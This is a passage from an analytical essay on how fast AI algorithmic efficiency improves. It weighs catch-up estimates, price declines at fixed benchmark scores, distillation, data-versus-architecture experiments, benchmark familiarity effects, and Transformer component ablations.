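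Hard problems also tend to show faster progress than easy ones. In the SAT competitions that Grace analysed, industrial and handcrafted problems that had taken under a second needed 9% less time each year, and those that had taken over 100 seconds needed 24% less. One earlier study that Koch and colleagues review found that mixed-integer programming became 12 times faster on average between 1997 and 2002, but 528 times faster on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Some of this difference comes from selecting problems by how long they used to take. Reordering a problem's constraints can greatly change a solver's running time, so some of the selected problems were slow for the old version only by chance.

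Test collections are also biased samples. Rothberg (2026), in *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms*, explains that the solver company Gurobi gets many of its test models from customers who are having trouble with them, which favours awkward cases. But customers usually send the smallest model that shows the trouble, so very large models are rare. Rothberg therefore had a language model write programs that generate realistic problems of many sizes in six application areas, and measured how running time grows with size.

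One of the methods he tested, PDHG, is recent and runs well on graphics processors. In production planning, its running time grew roughly in proportion to problem size, while the older interior-point method's grew as size to the power of about 1.7. A tenfold increase in problem size therefore increases PDHG's relative advantage about fourfold. This effect did not appear in power station scheduling. PDHG's answers are also less accurate, and when Rothberg added a step that makes both methods' answers precise, PDHG was clearly faster in only one of the five areas where both succeeded. Even for a fully specified problem, the newer method's gain depends on the application, the problem size and the accuracy the user needs.

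### What carries over to machine learning

Sherry and Thompson chose their problems from textbooks, so their sample included the many algorithm families that did not improve. Estimates of AI progress instead use benchmarks on which a later model has already matched an earlier one with less compute, which excludes tasks without progress. The true spread between AI tasks is therefore probably wider than the published spread.

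The problem with unfinished runs applies here too, because catch-up progress, like the 50-fold figure, covers only what older methods could already do. In discussing its own estimates, OpenAI says that when a capability first appears, better algorithms may have reduced the compute it needs from an infeasible amount to a large but feasible one. It thinks such steps usually represent more progress than the efficiency gains that follow.

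Unlike sorting, recognising images to 79.1% accuracy has no problem size from which to calculate an algorithm's gain. The length of a list is the same for every sorting method, so anyone who knows the step counts of bubble sort and merge sort can calculate the gain for a list of any length. In AI, the number of parameters and the amount of training text describe a particular model, and training compute measures the work put in, although a method's gain can change with it. The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold, but researchers can't calculate the gain at 95% accuracy or in translation from that figure and have to measure each separately.

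## Does the rate change with the score that has to be matched?

To measure the rate at a single score, researchers choose the score and sort the models that reach it by release date. They keep each model that took less training compute than every earlier one, then fit a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of those models' compute against release date. If the line falls by s a year, the compute needed for that score falls by a factor of 10^s a year.

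Aaron Scher did this for 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He used the Intelligence Index, a ten-benchmark average from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023–Aug 2025 | 15.7× |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023–Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 10.9× |
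| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024–Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024–Sep 2025 | 16.6× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan–Sep 2025 | 25.9× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan–Sep 2025 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 6 | Feb–Sep 2025 | about 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | Aug–Sep 2025 | 2.1× |
| 55 | 2 | Aug–Sep 2025 | 11.3× |
| 60 | 2 | Aug–Sep 2025 | 5.7× |

The median is 16×. The 60× in the title is a weighted mean of the slopes (57× before rounding). Scher chose the weights by judgement and set them to zero for thresholds of 50 and above. Without the line for the threshold of 45, the weighted mean falls to about 25×.

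### Why neighbouring scores give such different rates

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is 8.6× a year for models scoring 20, 210× for those scoring 25 and 16.6× for those scoring 30, which is hard to believe. Much of this variation comes from extrapolating short periods to a full year. For a line through two models, the yearly factor is the ratio of their compute, raised to the power 1/t, where t is the time between them in years. If one compute estimate is wrong by a factor of 3, the yearly factor is off by a factor of 1.6 over the 28 months covered at a score of 20, 7 over the seven months at 45, and almost 70,000 over the five weeks at 50. Fitting the line to more models reduces such errors but doesn't remove them.

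This makes the extreme results less surprising. At a score of 45, the fitted line falls about 330-fold in just under seven months, and extending it to a full year gives 30,000×. The 2.1× at a score of 50 comes from two models whose estimated compute differs by about 7%, far less than the uncertainty in either estimate.

The first model on a line can also be much better than the score requires. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 21.5 and is the first model on the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20. Its compute is a poor guide to what a score of 10 needed at the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 8.3 a few months earlier, but the data has no compute estimate for it. When Scher kept only the compute estimates that Epoch AI labels as confident, which excluded GPT-4, the rate at a score of 10 fell from 70× to 1.15×.

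The first model to reach a score may also have used more compute than it needed, which inflates the measured rate. Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute, is the first model on the line for a score of 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, and as Scher points out, nobody improved algorithms by an order of magnitude in that week. The problem gets worse when the less certain compute estimates are included, because Grok 4 is then the first model on the line for 50, and the yearly factor there becomes about 3 × 10¹⁶. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a similarly implausible rate based on a single pair of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around 5 times less compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

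Errors in the compute estimates don't cancel out either, because the method uses the lowest values. A model whose compute is underestimated can set a record and change the fitted trend, while an overestimate usually has no effect unless the model was the first to reach the score. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200× because a couple of database entries were wrong, which Scher then corrected.

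### What survived the objections

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that two models known for poor efficiency, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, largely determined the results. He suggested one rate for catching up with models like those and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. He also thought that a method whose results range from 1.15× to 19,400× in a single version of the analysis can't be reliable.

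Scher had already tested how far each line depends on one model by removing each record-setting model in turn and refitting the line to the new set of records. Without Grok 3, the line at 45 still falls by about 3,300× a year. In reply to the objection, he removed both suspect models from the whole analysis, which lowered the weighted mean from 57× to 44× and left the median at 16×. Shah conceded that his claim about the two models was wrong but still considered the drop to 44× significant, because it probably came from Grok 3 alone.

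In the leave-one-out test, removing one model can move the rate at a score of 40 anywhere from 8.5× to about 17,000×, and at a score of 10 from 1.15× to 10 million×, so the estimate at any single threshold is not very reliable. But at eight of the nine thresholds tested, even the lowest result was about 8× or more. This is good evidence that catch-up on this index was faster than the usual estimate of 3× a year, and Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress.

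Other weaknesses are harder to test. Some of the older index scores were estimates, and Artificial Analysis had not explained how they were made. Starting the analysis in July 2024 avoids most of them and gives a median of 17×. The data also omit private models with unknown compute. One of these, OpenAI's o1, would have been the first model at Grok 3's level. It plausibly took less compute, and if so, the line for a score of 45 is too steep. Shah expected such omissions to bias the rate downwards more often than upwards. He was more concerned that newer models replace some training compute with compute at the time of use, by reasoning at length before answering, and that developers increasingly train for the benchmarks.

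Scher's overall estimate for catch-up is about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. For progress in all of training, Epoch AI's best guess is 10×, with an interval from 2× to 50×. Both are judgements that combine several kinds of evidence, and Epoch AI's interval lies within Scher's.

### The forecast for September 2026

Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute (80% interval 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴). That is 20 times less than the estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released a year earlier and scored 65.9. Shah, who disagreed with Scher about the method and took the data at face value, predicted a similar figure of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 13 times less.

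Nobody seems to have checked either forecast, and a score of 65 is no longer comparable with a 65 at the time of the forecasts, because the index has changed. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that Artificial Analysis had removed three of the index's best-known tests. In June the company upgraded three more and gave more weight to tasks that models carry out as agents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). After these changes, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a successor to the model in the forecast, scored 44, and the highest score was 60. In September the company removed GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, because models had saturated it. Later that month two very strong models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both scored 53.

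Taken literally, then, the forecast would require a model trained with little compute to beat some of the best in the world. To score it fairly, someone would have to run the ten old tests on small models from 2026 whose training compute is known. Small models did keep catching up. Willison (2026) notes that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 in August, one point behind a model with 753 billion parameters and another with 1.7 trillion. But training compute also depends on the amount of training text and on how many parameters a model uses for each token, so this comparison doesn't give a rate of progress.

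### Prices at a fixed score

Prices are public, so studying them requires no compute estimates. In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI fitted lines in the same way to the price per million tokens. They used six benchmarks and the scores at which a new model had set a record. Depending on the benchmark and the score, prices fell by 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, prices fell by 40× a year.

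Small differences in the score also change the rate. Calculated from Epoch AI's published fitted prices, the rate on GPQA Diamond is about 47× a year for GPT-4 Turbo's score of 50% and about 860× a year for GPT-4o's score of 53%. Both lines end in December 2024 with Phi 4, at $0.12, but the first starts at $15 in November 2023 and the second at $7.50 in May 2024. A difference of three points, about the standard error of one score on this test, changes the rate 18-fold because the second line covers a shorter period.

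The effect of a higher score is therefore hard to separate from the effect of a later start. Epoch AI checked this by removing all data from before 2024, and the median rate rose from 50× to 200×. Rates rose even for scores that models had reached before 2024, so the date probably accounts for much of the apparent effect of the score.

Comparing benchmarks from the same starting model removes that problem. GPT-4 Turbo is the starting point of a line on five of the six benchmarks, always at $15 in November 2023. The rates in the table are again calculated from the published fitted prices.

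| Benchmark | GPT-4 Turbo's score | Cheapest later match | Price fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, $0.18 | 36× |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50% | Phi 4, $0.12 | 47× |
| MATH level 5 (hard mathematics) | 36% | Phi 4, $0.12 | about 160× |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 74% | Phi 4, $0.12 | about 170× |
| Chatbot Arena (human preference) | 1,256 points | Gemini 1.5 Flash, $0.13 | about 240× |

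The three lines that end with Phi 4 have the same starting price, final price and dates, which alone would give a rate of 79× a year on all three. The fitted rates differ because the prices in between differ. In July 2024, GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4 Turbo on both mathematics tests for $0.26, while the cheapest model to match it on GPQA Diamond still cost $3.50. Cheap models did catch up earlier in mathematics than in science, but only by about five months.

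### The cost of running a whole benchmark

A low price per token is little help if a model needs many more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted

$$\ln P = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{S}{1-S} + \beta_2 t$$

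where P is the cost of running the benchmark, S the score as a fraction and t the date in years. The cost of a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year, and the formula assumes that this factor is the same for every score. Their main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, after cheaper hardware |
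|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× (0.7–32) | too few models | too few models |

(The ranges are 90% intervals. The one for software includes no fall in cost at all.)

The figure of about 3× a year for algorithms comes from the last column. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of the computing, and a fall in price should reflect lower computing costs rather than thinner profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues then adjusted for a 30% annual fall in hardware costs. The remaining fall includes the effects of better data and distillation as well as algorithms in the narrow sense.

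That 3× depends heavily on which models are counted. With all open models included, the hardware-adjusted factor is 1.9× on AIME and 0.85× on GPQA Diamond, and the latter would mean that costs rose slightly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many models are built for other goals, such as speed. Leaving those models out is reasonable for someone who wants to know the cheapest way to reach a score, but the 3× then describes the best offers, not the typical model.

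Their overall rates are far below most of Epoch AI's, and they give three reasons: they counted the extra tokens that recent models use, their data began in 2024 and so missed the possibly unusual first years of the market, and they had many more models for each benchmark. The second reason fits badly with Epoch AI's finding that prices fell faster after the start of 2024. The first is probably important, because Epoch AI excluded reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI did, however, compare token prices with the cost of whole evaluations, and the largest gap it found was between 400× and 200× a year. Fitting one rate to all scores also averages out extremes like the 860×.

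When Gundlach and colleagues divided the models into ranges of GPQA Diamond scores, the cost fell 31× a year in the highest range and 1.7× in the lowest. This is the best evidence that catch-up is faster at higher scores. Some of the difference may come from pricing, since in the range from 40% to 60% they saw a sudden drop for private models but not for open ones. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* found that the prices of open models fall more slowly and at more similar rates across levels of MMLU.

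This uncertainty matters for predicting whether AI that does AI research could keep speeding up its own progress without more computing power. Tadepalli (2026) modelled this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, using the 3.2× from GPQA Diamond as his main estimate of efficiency progress. He combined it with three slower estimates based on training to get about 2.5× a year. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

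### One pair of models, three different rates

Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher on the Intelligence Index.

| | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B (reasoning) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 11× less |
| Price per million output tokens | $0.40 | $0.60 | 1.5× more |
| Output tokens to run the index | 8.5 million | about 60 million | 7× more |
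| Cost of running the index | $3.40 | about $38 | 11× more |

This is progress of about 47× a year when measured by training compute, but an 11-fold decline when measured by the cost of getting the answers. Prices vary widely between providers, and Scher suspects that the newer model is cheaper to run per token. Long reasoning lets a model reach a score with less training but makes each answer more expensive. Scher considers the cost of answers mostly unimportant for catastrophic risks, since a bad actor could afford it. Shah replied that the cost matters for the most demanding tasks that models can usefully do today.

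Even without reasoning, the rates for training and use should differ. Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, while the compute for each token of an answer depends on the number of parameters but not on the amount of training text. If developers cut both the parameters and the text by a factor of 4, training compute falls 16-fold but compute per token falls only 4-fold. Scher's median of 16× and the 3× in *The Price of Progress* may therefore be closer than they look. This argument is rough, because developers often train small models on more text, not less.

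Token prices fall much more slowly when they are not tied to a fixed score. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked prices by market tier and found that they halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fell 1.9× and 1.6× a year. These rates leave out the improvement in each tier's models over time. Costs rose at the top of the market, where Gundlach and colleagues found that running whichever model held the record on a benchmark became 3× to 18× more expensive each year, as the record-holders grew larger and reasoned for longer.

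### How distillation speeds up catching up

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the 3× yearly fall in the cost of use to distillation. It argues that as the largest models improve, so do the small models that learn from their outputs, which then reach scores that used to require a large model. The post proposes this explanation without measuring it, but there is some direct evidence on how much distillation can save.

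Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines DeepSeek's distillation of its reasoning model R1 into smaller Qwen2.5 models. Distillation took several times less compute than reaching the same scores through more pre-training on GPQA Diamond, and several orders of magnitude less on MATH. The saving also depends on the score. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters got 92.8% on MATH, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on GPQA Diamond, where R1 got 71.5%. A developer could have used this model to reach 90% on MATH, but would have needed the 32-billion-parameter one to reach 60% on GPQA Diamond.

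Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation cuts the training compute needed for a broad set of abilities by a factor of several. Even a reduction of that size could explain a large part of the gap between 3× and 16× a year, since estimates usually count only the small model's training, as in the DistilBERT example. Scher deliberately included distilled models because developers who are catching up can use existing models. That is the right choice for predicting how soon others will match a given capability, but the rate then depends on access to a stronger model and would fall if leading companies kept their best models to themselves.

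## How much of a measured gain is specific to the test?

Developers improve a model's training text through distillation, more careful filtering of web pages, and worked examples that they pay experts to write. All of these can lower the training compute needed for a given score. But text chosen to teach a model to answer quiz questions and solve mathematics problems may help with little else, so a gain measured on such tests may not carry over to other tasks.

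Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers used to train on web pages with little selection, but now they use heavily processed and often artificial text that covers the tasks they want models to do well. His example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training method as Llama 2 but performs far better. He guesses that Llama 2 still does better on old internet forums and spam, which nobody tests. Millidge did not measure how much the data contributed. Epoch AI calls his the best argument for this view and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. But it is unsure whether better data can account for the measured progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and artificial data also found very fast progress.

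Millidge also proposed checking this by training old and new types of model on old and new data with the same compute. He expected the data to explain most of the difference.

### Old and new recipes on old and new text

Two researchers published an experiment much like this in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public text collection and one openly published model recipe, meaning a network design with its training method and settings. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text collections range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

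The researchers trained the combinations from scratch with five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each budget, they tried several model sizes and kept the one that best predicted text held back from training. They then compared models using OLMES, a combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Comparing loss would be unfair for models trained on different collections, since each model is better at predicting text like its own training data. To calculate the gain, they divided the compute used to reach the older version's score by the least compute the newer version needed to match it.

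| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45–1.57) |
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19–1.29) |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× (1.49–1.65) |

(The ranges are one standard deviation either way. The 15× is the yearly rate of 1.57× compounded over six years.)

If the two gains were fully independent, they would multiply to 44×, but the joint gain is 15×. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the low ends of the separate ranges multiply to 26×, above the joint range's high end of 20×. Still, the researchers describe the two effects as mostly independent. They trained models with all 49 combinations of recipe and collection at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and found that adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each collection explained 88% of the variation in scores.

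Both results can be true. The fit can be good across 49 combinations even if the one that pairs the newest recipe with the newest text falls short. Also, effects that add up when measured in points multiply when measured in compute only if every combination gains the same number of points from each tenfold increase in compute. The newest combination matches the 2019 score at about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the newer recipe may help less at such a small scale.

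Because the two gains overlap, the share credited to data depends on which change comes first. If the joint gain has the same starting point as the separate ones, switching to the 2025 text first would give 12×, and the 2025 recipe would then add only 1.25×. In the opposite order, the recipe would give 3.7× and the text 4×. The finding that data gave over three times as much as recipes therefore applies to each change made alone. On a logarithmic scale, data's share of the joint gain could be anywhere from about half to nine tenths.

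One anomaly suggests that the results depend on the test. At the largest budget, GPT-NeoX's recipe scored below GPT-2's on OLMES but predicted held-out educational web text better, so it counts as an improvement if progress is measured by loss and a decline if it is measured by OLMES. This is weak evidence, since NeoX did better on OLMES at the smaller budgets and the researchers suspect noise.

The other anomaly is more informative. The Pile, a newer collection than OpenWebText, gave much worse scores. It combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, and the researchers think that little of this helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of programming or legal reading might well have ranked the two collections the other way round. (The Pile is also much larger, so they expect it to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales.)

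The researchers expect that coding or problem-solving tests would have given very different numbers. They also warn that small models may benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen text, because they have less capacity to waste. The learning rate was the main training setting they tuned, so the recipe gains are less certain than the ranges suggest. Most of the collections come from the same archive of web pages, which leaves out artificial text and text by paid experts. Some recipe improvements mainly keep very large training runs stable or make long inputs practical, and their value doesn't appear in runs of this size. For these reasons, the joint rate of 1.57× a year doesn't refute the usual 3×.

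### Which gains show up on which test

Steven Byrnes's post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides improvements in language models into five kinds. Its figures are rough guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience training such models.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | The transformer, later designs, better optimisers | The transformer, then perhaps 10× since 2018 |
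| Longer inputs | Ways to use less memory | Probably large, but no estimate |
| Tuning to the hardware | Faster code, less precise numbers | 3× to 20× for a fixed set-up, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert examples, filtering, artificial text, distillation | No general estimate |
| New kinds of training and use | Human feedback, long reasoning, images, tools | Not expressed as efficiency |

Byrnes gives a number for data in only one case, Karpathy's nanochat. He splits its 600-fold saving over GPT-2 into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning and 8× from better data. The last three multiply to 100×, about twice what remains after Gundlach's larger correction for hardware. Still, the 8× for data is close to the 12× in the experiment and to Gundlach's estimate of about 10×. All three figures compare recent web text with the data OpenAI used in 2019 or an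 imitation of it, so they may not apply to more recent improvements in data.

Byrnes also argues that better data raises benchmark scores but hardly helps models predict a fixed collection of text. If he is right, the rate of 3× a year that Ho and colleagues measured on text prediction includes little of the progress in data, while rates measured on benchmark scores include much more. Two sound studies of the same models could then find different rates.

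Commenters on the post objected to the categories. One pointed out that training with human feedback or reinforcement learning counts as an efficiency gain on benchmarks, because it lets a small model match a larger one without such training. The commenter also doubted that anyone can separate data from algorithms here, since practice problems for reinforcement learning are useless without the method that learns from them. Byrnes agreed that these changes matter, but thought they had little to do with the published rates he was examining.

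Another commenter compared models on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched the scores of two model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as a sign that DeepMind had better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training text included about 20 times more books, which could explain the difference just as well. Nobody has separated the two explanations. A trend line through these models would show efficiency falling tenfold in two years. Comparing models by release date relies on developers having access to similar data and methods, which they clearly did not have here.

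### Practice for the type of test

Training data can also prepare a model for the form of a test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" for practices such as adding multiple-choice questions that aren't on the test to the training text, or choosing the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. These practices are permitted, whereas training on the test questions themselves is cheating.

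They studied 56 base models, which are models that have had only the first, general stage of training. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices, by fitting

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where A is accuracy, C the training compute, r the score from guessing and c_e the level of log C at which scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

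At equal compute, the newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models (trained them a little further) on the same practice material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead fell to half a percentage point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero.

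Changing the form of the questions had a similar effect. In a cloze test, the researchers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. ARC, in the table, is a set of school science questions.

| Test | Newer models' lead, multiple choice | After equal practice | Newer models' lead, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 points | about 0.5 | about 1 |
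| ARC | 12 points | about 1 | about 0 |
| HellaSwag | 11 points | about 1 | about 1 |

(None of the differences in the last two columns is statistically significant.)

The newer models look much more efficient than the older ones when MMLU questions are multiple choice, but hardly better when the same models answer the same questions in cloze form. Most of their lead on MMLU therefore probably reflects skill at choosing from a list rather than more knowledge. Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorised answers should have done better on the cloze version too.

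As a further check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave only some of the older models the practice material. Those models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without practice, slightly more than the newer models' real leads. When the researchers gave all these models practice, the leads disappeared.

Fine-tuning a model on practice examples can look like a very large increase in compute. Without practice, the older models' MMLU scores began to rise above guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, their scores began to rise at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A study with a threshold just above guessing would record a 23-fold efficiency gain, even though the fine-tuning added very little compute and no new method.

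Some progress remains after the correction. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy at each level of compute, with and without the newer models, and measured the area between the two curves. Giving all models equal practice on the test task reduced that area about sixfold on MMLU and fivefold on GSM8K. Comparing models at equal training compute also misses some progress, because many newer models are smaller and trained on more text than would be ideal for their compute. Llama 3 8B took about as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B and performs about as well, but is much cheaper to run.

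How much of a measured gain practice removes also depends on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on different sets of 1,000 examples, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative needs only one solved example. The model first learns from that example by reinforcement learning. It then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded when its answer matches the most common one among its attempts. The choice of example changed the result by less than a point.

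Wang and Heckel applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model and to versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. In published results, the further training had added 27 points on average. After equal practice, the gap almost vanished. They conclude that much of the reported gain comes from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But their practice method is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training they were evaluating, so the base model may have learned some of the missing skill during practice. The result does show that a model can close most of the gap with little compute.

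One version, distilled from DeepSeek's R1, kept its lead. This suggests that distillation can pass on more than familiarity with a type of question.

### Should forecasters discount benchmark rates?

Forecasters considered this problem before anyone had measured it in language models. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors" estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Her main source on algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown, but she thought their halving time of 16 months was too fast for her purpose.

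*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) quotes her reasons at length. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, and large groups of researchers can work directly on improving the score. Nobody can do that for transformative AI, because nobody has trained a transformative model yet. Researchers have to work on substitutes, such as image classifiers or language models, and only part of each gain may carry over. Transformative AI may also require advances on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

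Cotra lowered the rate by judgement and wrote that many readers would want to change it. Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* gives her assumption as a doubling of efficiency every two to three years, or about 1.3× to 1.4× a year, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 1.7×. According to Epoch AI, Davidson used a similar argument in his own forecasts. Over ten years, algorithms become 16× more efficient if efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, 180× if it doubles every 16 months, and 59,000× if it triples every year.

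Alexander thinks the main error in Cotra's forecast was her assumed rate of algorithmic progress, about 30% a year. Epoch AI later estimated 200%, or 3×. He argues that the figures differ because matching AlexNet is an easy task, on which researchers had already made the simple improvements, while advancing the most capable systems is hard. The evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. Hernandez and Brown found a similar rate for matching ResNet-50, which is more accurate than AlexNet, and Epoch's figure comes from predicting text, not from the most capable systems.

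The discount explains only about a third of Cotra's shortfall, measured on a logarithmic scale. Without it, she would have used 1.7× a year, still far below 3×. The rest comes from her choice of image classification as the reference task. The 3× figure can't show that discounting was wrong, because it too comes from a test on which researchers try to improve their scores. A proper check would measure how fast the compute needed for useful work falls, using tasks that nobody had targeted.

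Epoch AI thinks this should make forecasters only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, since models do generalise to some extent, though it can't say how much. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found some generalisation, with practice on one set of multiple-choice questions preparing models for ARC and HellaSwag too. But those tests are also multiple-choice, a format that most useful work doesn't share.

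OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2× to 5× a year from this comparison. Part of that gain may be familiarity with multiple-choice questions, because MMLU is one of the tests on which newer models' lead nearly disappeared when older and newer models were given the same practice. Nobody seems to have done this with GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b.

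The correction for test-specific gains should differ between published rates. Training on practice questions probably does little to help a model predict Wikipedia articles, so Ho and colleagues' 3× needs a smaller correction than Scher's 16×, which comes from an average of well-known benchmarks. Correcting both would bring the estimates closer together, but the available experiments are too small, or too different from those studies, to show by how much.

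## Does the rate depend on the scale of training and the old method used for comparison?

The experiments on old and new text used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about ten million times less than the largest training runs. Their results carry over to large models only if a method's gain stays the same as compute grows. In classical computing it often doesn't. For example, merge sort's advantage over bubble sort grows with the length of the list. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether this also happens in language models and concluded that most of the improvements they tried give a roughly constant gain, but that the largest one, the switch to the Transformer, gives a far larger gain in large training runs than in small ones.

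The strongest language models before the Transformer were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary of what came before. In a Transformer, each token can draw directly on all the tokens before it. A mixture-of-experts model is a Transformer with many alternative blocks, called experts. It uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have many more parameters without needing more compute per token. Researchers call a Transformer without experts dense.

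### Testing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on text from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. For each type of network, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and used the results to set the learning rate for the other runs. Training the largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual formula. The final experiments took only three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

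To measure each improvement separately, they took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an older one. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions reached.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising values before each block | Normalising after each block | 1.87× |
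| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05× |

These gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer, close to the 2017 original, that combined the older activation function, position encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version needs 3.55 times less compute than the retro one, but they measured only 1.33×. With the switch from LSTMs included, the prediction is 21.7× and the measured gain is 7.9×. They suggest that the parts of a method are suited to each other, so replacing one modern part with an older one increases the compute needed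 by more than that part contributed to the overall gain.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The measured gains of 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted to many runs, and comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7× and 5.9×. Either way, the combined gain is smaller than the product.

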